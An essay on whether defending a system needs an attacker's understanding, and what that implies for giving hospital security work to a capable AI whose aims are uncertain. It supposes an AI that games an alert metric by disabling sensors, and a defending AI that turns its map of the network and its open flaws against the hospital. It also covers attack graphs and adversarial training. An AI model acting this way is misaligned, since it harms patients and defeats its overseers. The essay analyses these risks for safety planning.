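# Whether defending a system requires an attacker's understanding of that system

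## The argument and the security terms it uses

Computer security is the work of keeping a system, such as a hospital's network or a bank's payment software, from doing things its owner forbids. Many practitioners hold that nobody can do this well without knowing how an attacker would break in. If they are right, an AI that learns to protect a system may learn to break it at the same time. Developers still have no dependable way to establish what a very capable AI's goals are, so the choice of such an AI's first jobs depends partly on whether defense requires an attacker's understanding, meaning knowledge of a system that would let someone plan a successful attack on it.

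### An AI that secures a hospital

Hospitals are a realistic case because the US government is already funding software to take over much of their defense, through a program called UPGRADE at the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). According to the program page, ARPA-H's *UPGRADE*, health care technology can take over a year to fix at scale, while the better makers of consumer products need days or weeks. Hospitals have many connected devices and few IT staff, and they can rarely take a machine out of use long enough to test an update. Hodson (2026), in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices*, reports that critical security updates take an average of 491 days to reach hospital equipment. ARPA-H has committed up to $43 million to ten teams, which are listed in its *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against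 cyber threats*.

Suppose a hospital hands the whole job to a single AI agent. Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*, a post he wrote after agents from his own company, OpenAI, broke into another firm's systems in 2026, advises organizations on how to do roughly this. His advice and the UPGRADE projects together give a fair idea of what the agent would come to know:

- How the network is really built. Brockman recommends giving the agent approved access to code, configurations and technical documentation. In UPGRADE, a team at Northeastern University is building "digital twins", detailed software replicas, of the devices across an entire hospital system.
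- Which flaws are still open. The agent receives the backlog of scanner findings, security tickets, bug reports and earlier assessments, and has to separate the flaws an intruder could really use from the noise.
- How an intruder could get from one place to another. OpenAI has its models continuously list and probe possible attack paths through its own infrastructure, including accounts with more privileges than they need.
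- What the alarms catch. The agent reads logs and old alerts and recommends what to do about each, so it also learns what the staff tend to dismiss.
- How skilled intruders work. One UPGRADE team, Hawksbill, is modeling the decisions of expert hackers, and another, HRL, wants a flaw detector that imitates their workflow.
- Which failures would hurt patients most. Siemens Healthineers plans to simulate devices, staff and patient visits in order to decide which flaws to fix first, and when.

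A human head of security would want all of this too. But an attacker could use a list of repairs ranked by importance to patients equally well as a list of targets. And if an update takes 491 days to arrive, the agent's knowledge of an unpatched flaw could stay usable for more than a year.

### The security terms

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files or devices and demands payment to unlock them. On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware attack hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

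A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a system do what its owner forbids. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a center that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists configuration choices, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as causes, along with programmers' mistakes. All the NHS organizations that WannaCry infected had the same vulnerability in their copies of Windows.

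An exploit is a working procedure or program that uses a vulnerability. WannaCry spread using EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had written for its own use. The agency had known of the underlying Windows flaw for several years without telling Microsoft. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability or, under the definitions in Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, at least reduces it. Microsoft had a patch for this flaw before the attack, and in March and April 2017 NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, sent out critical alerts urging organizations to install it. Most of the infected NHS devices were running a supported version of Windows without the patch.

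A threat model is a structured account of what someone is protecting, what can go wrong and what they are doing about it. In a very short one, a hospital might note that its infusion pumps matter most and that ransomware could reach them from an office computer, and so decide to put the pumps on a separate network.

Threat intelligence is information about real attackers, their tools and their habits. NIST, the US standards agency, reserves the term in its glossary entry *threat intelligence* for information that someone has combined, analyzed or interpreted to help others make decisions. Judging by NIST's entry *threat intelligence report*, a typical product is a written document about particular attackers, their methods and the kinds of systems they target.

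A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to test the defenses. NIST's definition of *red team* covers only groups of people, but AI agents can now do the same job. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes hiring outside experts who try to get past all of the company's safeguards from start to finish, as a determined and well-funded adversary might.

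A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. For example, an AI that a hospital rewards for keeping the number of security alerts low might come to pursue the low number for its own sake and disable the sensors. In misuse, by contrast, a person with bad aims directs an AI that does as it is told. Much of what AI companies do about dangerous security knowledge, such as vetting customers and watching accounts for abuse, deals with misuse. Vetting does little about a misaligned AI, since the hospital in this example gives it the knowledge in good faith.

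### The argument

1. Effective defense of a system requires an attacker's understanding of it.
2. Whoever does the defending, human or AI, must hold that understanding itself.
3. That understanding is a large part of what a misaligned AI would need to do serious harm.

Therefore, defensive work needs alignment as strong as work that openly involves attack.

An attacker's understanding here includes both general skill at finding weaknesses and knowledge of the particular system's structure, open flaws, likely attackers and blind spots. Premises 1 and 2 imply that an AI that defends a hospital effectively also has what someone would need to plan an attack on it. By premise 3, the AI has much of what it would need to do serious harm if its aims were bad. The last step relies on a further principle, that how confident developers need to be in an AI's aims before giving it a job depends on how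 much harm it could do with what the job provides, whatever the job's title. Few people would let an AI whose aims were in doubt write exploits for an army. If the argument is sound, a hospital should be as reluctant to let the same AI sort through its backlog of open flaws.

"A large part" is a weaker claim than "as strong". Offensive work may also give an AI finished exploits, practice in using them and standing permission to break into systems. Someone could therefore accept all three premises and still require slightly less of a defender. The conclusion holds in full only if an AI that already has the understanding can easily gain these other things.

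The idea behind premise 1 is common in the industry. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that defensive and offensive work in computer security "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) makes a similar point about AI capabilities, which help defenders find and repair flaws and help criminals attack on a larger scale. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Congress's audit office, describes both defenders who use AI to find flaws in source code and an attacker who had AI agents test malicious code against security products. Premise 1 is stronger than these claims of overlap, because two trades can share most of their knowledge without either needing all of the other's.

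### Defense as the first job for powerful AI

The conclusion matters because defense is a popular choice for the first serious work that very capable AI should do. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, restates a program he had proposed about a year before, called "differential defensive acceleration." It calls for speeding up technology while favoring technologies that improve people's ability to defend over those that improve their ability to do harm.

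*Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to AI companies. It defines "cognitive assets" as the quantity and quality of AI labor available to a company over a given period. A company can sell that labor or use it to build stronger AI. The essay's concern is that doing the latter would set off a feedback loop and could leave humanity permanently disempowered. It proposes that developers instead commit a significant share of the labor to defensive work, including computer security, alignment research, governance and protection against biological threats. It concedes that what counts as defensive is hard to specify in advance.

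In August 2026, OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urged governments to get capable defensive AI to hospitals, water utilities and local authorities. More than 150 organizations joined the call. A week later, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported that defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were already using the company's security models.

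The main case for these programs is that everybody who depends on the systems is better off if defenders find and fix the flaws before attackers reach them. Anyone who accepts the numbered argument can still believe this, but has to give up a belief that people easily infer from it, that defense is also the safer task to entrust to an AI whose aims are in doubt. For example, a hospital could become much better protected against criminals while also becoming much more vulnerable to the AI that defends it.

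A related objection appears on the forum LessWrong, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligent AI kills most or all of humanity, and Buterin had answered that defensive technology could make this much harder than the scenario assumes. The objection is that AIs would develop this technology and could fail to produce any defenses that would hinder them. The numbered argument applies even to an AI that does excellent defensive work, and perhaps most of all to that AI, since good work would be a sign of how much it had learned. Checking the quality of the AI's defensive work would therefore help with the LessWrong objection but not with the problem in the numbered argument.

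If the argument is right, developers cannot use defensive work as a low-risk first stage in which an AI earns their trust. They would need strong evidence that the AI is aligned before giving it that work, even though OpenAI and others are urging defenders to move quickly.

### How each premise could fail

Premise 1 fails if people can protect a system effectively without knowing how anyone would attack it. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) grants that finding flaws and running test break-ins serve both offense and defense, but he thinks the similarity between the two is easy to overstate. He notes that requiring a second proof of identity at login and restricting who may open which files are not offensive acts, and that weakening encryption is not a defensive one. But his examples concern acts, and premise 1 concerns knowledge. Whoever restricts access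 to a hospital's files must first learn who can open what. WannaCry suggests a clearer example. The National Audit Office reported that properly managing internet-facing firewalls would have guarded organizations against infection whether or not they had installed the patch, and a technician can block unneeded connections without knowing about the flaw WannaCry exploited.

If measures of that kind were enough everywhere, a hospital could keep the dangerous knowledge away from its AI and still have a good defender. If they were enough only for some tasks, such as setting up logins, the conclusion would hold only for the others, such as hunting for flaws, which would still need strong alignment. Lohn points out that the balance between such tasks may also change, since defense will look more like offense if finding flaws becomes more central to it.

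Premise 2 can be false even if premise 1 is true, because the person who understands the attack may not be the one defending the system. A hospital technician who installed the Windows patch in April 2017 closed the security hole without understanding it, because engineers at Microsoft already did. An AI in the technician's place would learn little that was dangerous. Strong alignment would then be needed for finding flaws and writing fixes, and developers could reserve that smaller job for people or closely supervised AI. UPGRADE has separate technical areas for replicating devices, finding flaws and developing defenses, so the knowledge might be kept separate, although the program aims at a single software suite that would bring it together again. Splitting the work can also leave those who understand a threat unable to make others respond to it. NHS Digital sent out alerts in 2017 but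 had no power to make a trust act on them.

Premise 3 could be false for either of two reasons. First, something other than a lack of knowledge might be holding a misaligned AI back. It might know every open flaw in the hospital and still be unable to act on the network unnoticed, and each flaw that the staff fix makes part of its knowledge useless. Defense would then be about as safe a first job as its supporters could wish. Second, a very capable AI might soon work everything out for itself. Brockman asked a publicly available model to assess his simple personal website and had a list of 13 issues in about 15 minutes. If an AI could do the same to a hospital it had never worked for, a defensive job would give it only a small head start. The argument would fail, but almost any job with an internet connection would then need the alignment that the argument demands of defenders.

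The conclusion could also be true because of the authority a defender has over the system, which has little to do with an attacker's understanding. After listing the 13 issues, the model spent about an hour fixing them. It opened a control panel in Brockman's browser, changed the security settings and moved the site to a different host. An AI with that much authority over a hospital's network could shut down the equipment without knowing how an outsider would get in.

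## What an attacker understands about a system

Someone planning an attack on a hospital's network would use five kinds of knowledge, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

### The five parts

Attack skill is the general ability to find and exploit weaknesses in a kind of system, such as Windows networks or door locks. A penetration tester, whom owners pay to try to break into their systems, is already very skilled when she starts work at a hospital, but she does not yet know what is on its network or which parts are badly protected.

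A system map is knowledge of how a particular system is built, connected and used in practice, which may differ from the official diagram. A technician who has run a hospital's network for twenty years knows that the heating controller shares a connection with the laboratory and that the night staff all log in under one name. If he has never considered that someone might abuse either fact, he has an excellent system map but no attack skill.

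Weak-point knowledge is knowledge of specific, unfixed flaws in one system. A hospital visitor who sees a password taped to a monitor has some of this knowledge, even if he does not know what the password opens, but he loses it when the ward changes the password. Knowing that a product has a flaw counts only if the person also knows that this hospital uses the product and has not fixed it. In the spring of 2017, anybody could learn that Windows had the flaw WannaCry later used, but few people knew which NHS computers still had it.

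An adversary model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and how they usually proceed. An analyst who follows ransomware gangs may know which ones attack hospitals and how they negotiate, without having seen a particular hospital's network or being able to break into any network. The model describes attackers rather than the system, and an attacker already knows his own plans, so it would help him mainly by showing which methods have worked for others and which ones the defenders expect.

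Coverage knowledge means knowing what a system's defenses detect or stop, and what they miss. A worker at an outside monitoring company might know that nobody reads the alerts from a certain server because so many are false. The worker could know this without knowing what the server does or whether it has any flaws.

People can have one of these parts without the others, but some parts make others easy to get. A skilled tester hired by the hospital to find weak points can often work them out from a good map. If an owner hides the list of open flaws from a skilled AI but lets it read the network's configuration, the AI will probably still find the flaws, but later.

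None of the five parts includes access, meaning a way to reach the system, such as a key or an account. An engineer who left last month may know everything about the network but have no working account. Intent is also separate, since a good head of security has all five parts and no wish to do harm. An attack also requires the practical ability to act, which includes time, tools and enough freedom from supervision to finish. An AI that could only write advice, which a person checked before acting on it, could have all five parts and still do little by itself.

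### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that good security professionals habitually think about how to make things fail, whereas engineers think about how to make them work. He once opened a toy ant farm with a friend and found a card in the box instead of ants. The buyer was to fill in an address, and the company would mail the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. When he heard of SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on somebody else's valuables and calling the police.

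Schneier makes the strong claim that people without this habit will "never notice most security problems". He means attack skill, mainly the noticing that comes before any technique. He noticed the ant company's problem without knowing anything about its mail room. He also separates the mindset from what he calls domain expertise, which includes cryptography and safecracking and which he thinks is far easier to teach.

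One of his examples, from a student's blog, shows how the habit combines with other knowledge. The student had picked up her car from a dealership after a service by giving the attendant only her last name. Other customers who collected their cars that way knew the same small part of how the system worked. She also asked whether a thief could do it, and so identified a possible weak point.

Schneier's evidence is a set of anecdotes. In *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals who strongly identified as having the mindset. They found that the interviewees described monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find flaws, and evaluating how much those flaws matter in a larger context. At least the last of these activities seems to require a map of the system as well as attack skill. Because all 21 believed they had the mindset, the interviews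 cannot show whether people without it notice fewer problems.

### Knowing a network better than its owners

In January 2016, Rob Joyce was head of Tailored Access Operations, the unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that breaks into foreign networks, and had earlier been deputy head of the agency's defensive directorate. According to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), he told defenders in a talk that month, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, that they have to know their network, including every device in it. He said that in many cases his unit knew networks "better than the people who designed and run them".

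Joyce was referring to the system map, and he described how outsiders build one. His teams would identify the key staff, the important email accounts and the extent of the network, then keep watching until they found a way in. They were interested in places where the network connected to other systems, such as heating and ventilation controllers.

He also said that previously unknown flaws were overrated, because a patient attacker can usually get into a large corporate network by easier routes, including known flaws that the owner has not patched. Knowing about the flaws did not protect the owners in the cases he cited, where NSA testers reported a network's flaws to its owner in writing, came back two years later and found the same flaws open.

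Joyce was amazed by how often organizations recorded suspicious activity in their logs and missed it. Endace (2017), which sells network recording equipment, quotes him as saying that one of his "worst nightmares" as an attacker was a device that captures all the traffic on a network, with someone paying attention to it.

Joyce told defenders to patch quickly, allow only approved programs to run and restrict permissions. These measures require good knowledge of the system and some discipline more than attack skill, and he did not recommend learning to break in. His talk did give defenders a model of the adversary, since he went through the six stages of an NSA intrusion in order.

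Joyce's remark about owners is an impression, and he gave no figures to support it. His unit chose its targets, and he may remember its successes best. Hackett (2016), in *NSA Top Hacker*, notes that he also left out of his talk a technique for which his unit was known. Schneier, in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, found nothing really surprising in the talk and wondered why the NSA had put Joyce on stage.

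Even if Joyce is right, the knowledge the owners lacked is not unique to attackers. Marcus Ranum, who wrote a firewall product in the 1990s, says in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) that a chief technology officer who doesn't know what the company's technology is doing cannot plan for capacity or disasters, let alone security. A hospital that made an accurate map of its systems to help it recover from floods would have much of what Joyce recommends.

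### "The same knowledge"

In July 2026, Schneier made a broader claim, this time about AI. His *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* considers whether developers could make AI models that are unable to hack into computers. He thinks they could not, for the same reason that nobody can teach doctors to treat poisonings without also teaching them to poison. "It's the same knowledge," he writes, and he applies this to construction and demolition as well as to cybersecurity. People want models that can review code, find vulnerabilities and fix them, and an attacker can use the same knowledge. (He adds that doctors and engineers rarely misuse theirs because their long training also instills a moral code.)

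A doctor who treats a poisoning knows what various substances do to the body, how fast they act and which tests reveal them. A poisoner could use nearly all of this, so Schneier is mostly right about general knowledge. But the doctor has to be ready for any patient who arrives, while a poisoner needs to understand only one substance. The poisoner also has to know something about the victim's habits, which medicine does not teach. And doctors often keep a patient alive by supporting breathing and circulation before anyone has identified the poison. Schneier's claim that any doctor could explain how to poison someone untraceably goes beyond his argument, because escaping detection depends on what investigators look for after a death, and a doctor does not obviously learn that by treating patients.

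The claim fits a locksmith better, because opening a door for a tenant who has lost her keys can take exactly the same technique as opening it for a burglar. Still, on an unfamiliar street, a locksmith has only attack skill. When a family hires him to secure their house, he also learns which window doesn't close properly and which rooms the alarm covers. An AI that is already good at finding flaws when it arrives at a hospital is in much the same position, so making it less skilled would be a different precaution from limiting what the hospital lets it see.

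A guard can follow a checklist without understanding burglars, though whoever wrote it may have understood them very well. Each night he tries thirty doors, looks at people's badges and phones a number if anything is wrong. Software engineers can sometimes work this way too. An article from SAFECode (2017), an industry group, describes an experiment in which test teams saw some examples and then had to find and exploit design weaknesses on their own. They found a few interesting bugs, but not nearly enough to justify the effort. The author concluded that not every engineer can think like a hacker, but that motivated engineers are effective when told specifically what to look for.

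A guard who follows the checklist still learns some of what an attacker would want to know. After a few months he knows which door sticks open, which camera is broken and how long each round takes. He could not plan a burglary, but his knowledge would be very useful to a gang that could.

Schneier's essay gives the reverse case of "script kiddies," a mocking name for people who attack computers with tools that others have written. They need very little skill and even less knowledge, because the tool's author supplied both. With some tools, they do not even need to know how the target is laid out, since they can try many systems until one has the right flaw. Schneier describes this as a gap between skill and ability, and he thinks AI is widening it quickly. Keeping an attacker's understanding from a person or an AI therefore does not make either harmless if they can get a finished tool.

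The guard and the script kiddie both rely on someone else's understanding of the attack. "The same knowledge" therefore describes what attack and defense need in total better than it describes what each attacker or defender has to know. How much each has to know also depends on the job. Schneier's own example from computing, a model that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, is close to the locksmith, while an AI that checks whether every laptop has the latest update is closer to the guard.

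### Four senses of "requires"

Suppose someone says that defense requires attack skill. The speaker could mean that a defender needs it for any of the following:

- Any protection at all. A defender without attack skill does no better than having no defender.
- Good protection. A defender without it cannot reach some stated standard, such as keeping out the criminals who try most hospitals in an ordinary year.
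- The best attainable protection. A defender without it falls short of the best result that anyone could get with the same budget.
- Protection against an attacker who adapts. Without it, the defense fails once somebody studies it and changes tactics to get around it.

The claim that a defender needs attack skill for any protection at all is the strongest of the first three, because it implies that good protection and the best protection require it too. It is false, since the guard gives some protection without attack skill, and so does a technician who simply blocks unneeded network connections. The claim about the best attainable protection is much easier to satisfy, because attack skill only has to improve the result a little for the money. It is easy to argue for this weaker claim and then proceed as if a stronger one had been established.

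The claim about adaptation concerns the opponent rather than the level of protection. In *Security Risks of Biometrics*, Schneier discusses a BBC report about a gang in Malaysia that cut off a Mercedes owner's finger to get past the car's fingerprint lock. Such a lock may work well against thieves who know only how to start a car without its key. More skill with locks would not have helped the designers foresee the gang's attack, but a better adversary model might have.

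Any of the five parts can replace attack skill in these claims, so "defense requires an attacker's understanding" could mean twenty different things. People who seem to disagree about it often mean different things by it.

James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, joked in *This World of Ours* (2014) that one's adversary is either the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, or not the Mossad. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *Mickens on Security* (2015), he said that simple habits such as choosing a good password are probably enough against anyone but the Mossad. Joyce wanted defenders to know every device they own. They could both be right, because Mickens was talking about good protection against ordinary criminals and Joyce about an opponent who keeps trying and adapts. In an example from Joyce's talk that Markman picks out in *Fast-Forward*, a vendor asks for special access to a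 network over a weekend to fix a problem. An attacker who has been waiting for such an opening can use it even if the network was well protected on Friday. Similarly, Shostack (2016), in *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, says that developers can "defend effectively" without knowing how attackers think. He is denying that good protection requires every developer to have a model of the adversary, which is compatible with Schneier's point about noticing flaws.

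Clearer definitions would settle only part of the dispute between Ranum and Schneier. Ranum calls it a mistake for security practitioners to teach themselves hacking, because the exploits they learn go stale once everyone has patched the flaws. He wants them to learn to design systems that nobody can hack. His objection mostly doesn't apply to Schneier's mindset, which is a habit of noticing and isn't made obsolete by a patch. But they still disagree about training. In *So You Want to Be a Security Expert*, Schneier advises beginners to practice breaking existing security systems as well as configuring and designing them. Ranum thinks the time would be better spent on design alone. Which of them is right depends on what makes people good designers.

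The answer can also depend on how unusual the system is. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the AI safety research institute MIRI, a security expert calls reasoning about adversaries mandatory. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the same character concedes that the builder of a very simple internet-connected system might look up how others usually guard against attackers and use software that others have already checked. A very novel system has no standard practice to look up, so its builder has to invent one.

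Such disputes can go on for a long time without evidence settling them. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives a logical reason. People can observe that an attacker has broken into a system, but no observation can establish that a system will stay safe. Observation therefore cannot refute the claim that some measure is necessary for security, because that would require an example of a system known to be secure without it. Herley had used a six-letter, lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the rule that secure passwords must be longer, because somebody might still guess his.

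Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. One could claim, for instance, that over the next two years hospitals whose security staff have no attack skill will suffer more ransomware infections than otherwise similar hospitals. If a large enough comparison found no difference, the claim would be wrong. The claim about attackers who adapt is especially hard to test this way. Whenever a defense holds, its critics can say that no sufficiently determined attacker has tried it yet, and Herley warns that no one can ever show that a condition as elastic as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" has been met. He also notes that adapting usually takes resources, so defenders need not assume that attackers can switch tactics without limit.

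The first premise of the argument about AI is that "effective" defense requires an attacker's understanding. If "effective" means only the best attainable defense, a hospital could accept slightly less protection and keep the dangerous knowledge away from its AI. The premise rules out that option only if it holds for good protection against the attackers the hospital is likely to face. Those attackers are often criminals who can move on to an easier victim, and they probably adapt less to any one hospital's defenses than an intelligence agency targeting that hospital would.

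## Choosing a defense by working out the best attack

Premise 1 is most plausible when "effective" means the best protection that a budget can buy against an attacker who studies the defense and adapts to it. A short mathematical argument supports it in that sense. Let x be a defense, such as a choice of which network connections to remove, let y be an attack, and let L(x, y) be the loss when that attack meets that defense. An attacker who has studied x will pick the y that does the most damage, so the number that matters to the defender is

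v(x) = max over y of L(x, y).

The defender wants the defense x that minimizes v(x), the damage that the best attack on x would do. To calculate v(x) exactly for even one defense, she has to solve the attacker's problem of finding the best attack. If she compares a hundred defenses this way, she solves that problem a hundred times, while the attacker solves it only once, for the defense she chose.

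To choose a defense, defenders need to know the best attack that would remain once it was in place, not just the best attack on the system today. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) models a test grid with 69 power lines, in which attackers can cut four lines and defenders can protect eight. Without any protection, the worst attack costs $915,023 an hour. An obvious plan is to protect the four lines cut in that attack and choose the other four as well as possible. The attackers then do best by cutting different lines, which costs $538,192 an hour. The best plan protects only two of the original four lines and reduces the cost to $421,028 an hour. The cost is almost 28% higher under the obvious plan because it uses too many protections against an attack that nobody would choose once they were in place.

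### A small attack graph

An attack graph is a map on which each link leads from one machine to another that an intruder could reach from it. Suppose part of a hospital's network has the eight links below, and removing a link takes staff time and makes the network less convenient to use.

| Link | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|
| Internet to mail server | 3 |
| Internet to web server | 4 |
| Mail server to workstation | 1 |
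| Web server to workstation | 1 |
| Web server to admin server | 2 |
| Workstation to admin server | 3 |
| Workstation to database | 2 |
| Admin server to database | 6 |

The hospital wants to block every route from the internet to its database of patient records. Removing the two links into the database would cost 8, and taking both internet-facing servers off the internet would cost 7. The cheapest solution costs 4 and removes the three links that lead inward from those servers: mail server to workstation, web server to workstation, and web server to admin server.

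No cheaper set of removals works, as we can see by treating each link as a pipe whose width is its removal cost. One unit of water can flow from the internet through the mail server and the workstation to the database. Another can flow through the web server and the workstation, and two more through the web server and the admin server. All four units fit through the pipes at once, so any set of removals that stops the flow must have a total cost of at least 4.

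The same map shows the attacker's shortest routes. There are three, each with three links, and they are the three that carried the water. Anyone who can compute the cut from this map can also use it to plan the intrusion.

The cut is certain to close every route only if the map shows every link. Suppose the mail server also sends a nightly backup straight to the admin server, and nobody recorded this. After the hospital spends its 4, an intruder can still get from the mail server to the admin server and on to the database. If the link had been on the map, with a removal cost of 1, the hospital could have closed every route for 5.

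### Lists, graphs and BloodHound

A defender who works from a list of valuable machines would probably have put the database at the top and protected it directly, for 8. John Lambert of Microsoft was describing this habit in April 2015 in the remark that gave Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* its title. He added that attackers win as long as defenders and attackers think in these ways. In the essay's example, Bob manages an important server from his own workstation. Even if the server is well protected, anybody else with administrator rights on Bob's workstation can reach it through him, and each of those people logs in to other machines too. Everything the server depends on therefore needs to be protected as thoroughly as the server itself.

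This mainly requires a better system map. The essay offers grounds for optimism, since defenders can have full information about their network while attackers have to study it piece by piece. In Joyce's experience, though, defenders often lack that information. Attack skill also helps in deciding what counts as a link. For example, a print server looks harmless to someone who has not considered that it delivers software to the machines that use it.

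A tool can supply much of that skill. Robbins recounts in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack* that he and two colleagues released BloodHound, a free program, about a year after Lambert's remark. It maps who can control what in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that most large organizations use to manage accounts and permissions. By his account, it does in seconds what used to take days or weeks by hand. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Community Edition*, the documentation for the free version, describes attackers using the program to find attack routes and defenders using it to eliminate them. SecurityWeek's *SpecterOps Updates BloodHound Active Directory Mapping Tool* lists malicious attackers among the program's users, along with hired testers and companies' own staff.

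The idea came from defensive work. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* that a 2009 paper that inspired BloodHound included a method for choosing which links to block. They also give a simple case in which a defender has to think about whole routes. Three accounts that an intruder might take over all lead to one machine, from which two links lead onward, and the defender can block only two links. If she chooses them one at a time, each time taking the link that helps most, she cuts off two of the accounts and leaves the third. Blocking both onward links would stop an intruder from any of the three, but she never considers it because blocking only one of them does no good.

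Large organizations can rarely close every route an intruder could take. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) therefore models a defender who can block only a limited number of links, and none that the organization needs for its normal operations. Each link has some chance of defeating the intruder, who takes the route with the best overall chance of success. Once the defense is fixed, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds that route quickly. Choosing the best links to block is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network, but the researchers' algorithms could handle computer-generated networks with tens of thousands of nodes.

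In this model, the defender's calculation includes the attacker's. If the budget runs out before every route is closed, whoever chose the defense can also identify the best route still open. An AI that did this work for a hospital would end up with an up-to-date plan for attacking it. Both teams used only synthetic networks, and the 2021 paper notes that an organization's real graph is sensitive information.

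### Proving an upper bound

The argument from v(x) is about finding the best defense. To know that a defense is good enough, a defender needs only an upper bound U(x), a number certain to be at least as large as v(x). If she can tolerate a loss of U(x), she can tolerate the worst attack, and she can often prove the bound without finding that attack. For example, a shop that never keeps more than $200 in its till cannot lose more than $200 from it, whatever a thief does.

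One plan that Brown and colleagues considered for the US oil reserve in Louisiana was to guard a ten-mile zone around each of the two storage sites. This preserves three-quarters of the system's capacity against any conceivable number of attacks. A planner could check that claim by assuming that everything outside the zones is lost, without choosing among attacks.

Trying out attacks gives a lower bound on v(x). If a red team does a certain amount of damage, v(x) is at least that large and may be much larger. For software, formal proofs can give an upper bound.

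For the hospital, a simple rule that internet-facing machines may not open connections inward could provide an upper bound. The rule blocks every route to the database on this map, because each one passes from an internet-facing machine to an inside one. It removes the same three links as the cheapest cut, for the same cost of 4. The technician applying it needs to know which machines face the internet, but does not need a map of what lies behind them. The rule would also have stopped the unrecorded backup, so it is safer than the calculated cut if the map is wrong.

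Industrial security experts already recommend a similar rule. *Secure Remote Access to ICS*, a guide from the security firm SEQRED, advises companies to block all incoming connections to the networks that run their machinery and to start any connection from the inside, outward to a buffer zone. Rockwell Automation's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology* summarizes part of a set of government guidelines as making all traffic outbound-only. NCSC NZ's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026) describes the guidelines as goals rather than minimum requirements.

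Under such rules, the system loses some functions. The hospital's web server could no longer look up an appointment when a patient asked for it. An inside machine would have to send it copies of the schedule, and these might be hours old. A supplier who wanted to repair equipment remotely would have to wait for someone inside to open a connection.

Following the rule can also cost more than necessary. Suppose that removing the link from the web server to the admin server cost 5 instead of 2, because online booking depended on it. The rule would then cost 7. With a map, the hospital would find a cut that takes the web server off the internet and removes the mail server's link to the workstation, for a total cost of 5. Doing without the map would therefore cost an extra 2, and the difference could be much larger on a bigger network.

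A more serious weakness is that the proof covers only the attacks in the model. When a nurse fetches her email, her own workstation opens the connection, so the rule allows it, and the message may be fraudulent. Guo and colleagues assume that intruders often start from an account they took over by email. An intruder on the workstation is one link from the database and has broken no rule about connections. Somebody with attack skill is more likely to notice that email is missing from the model, so a defender who relies on a bound still needs someone to have thought about attacks in general. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's NCSC, does not treat rules as a substitute for knowledge of the system either. It tells owners to make sure, before any design work, that they can judge when, how and where to permit connections.

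### Two ways to protect an image classifier

Researchers have tried both approaches on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Someone can often make a classifier give the wrong label by changing a picture so slightly that people do not notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the defender's problem in the same form as above. If θ stands for the classifier's internal settings and δ for a change to the picture, they look for

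min over θ of the average of [max over allowed δ of L(θ, picture + δ, correct label)].

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes the inner maximization, which is the search for the small change to an input that most increases the classifier's loss (a measure of its error), as "precisely the problem of attacking a given neural network". Its solution, adversarial training, runs this search on each training picture, adjusts the classifier to label the changed picture correctly, and then searches again on the adjusted classifier. The search may miss the worst change, but restarting it from 100,000 random points for each of several pictures kept producing similar losses. The paper conjectures that other methods using the same kind of information would not do much better.

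On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their classifier was right 46% of the time under the strongest attack they tried. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the leading public ranking now gets 75.28% right under a standard combination of four attacks. This approach also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The same classifier gets 93.6% of them right, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%. Across four rankings with 186 robust classifiers in all, the average shortfall against the best ordinary classifier ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points, partly because robust classifiers often use weaker designs. Against ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design, the average shortfall was 3.5 to 17.5 points.

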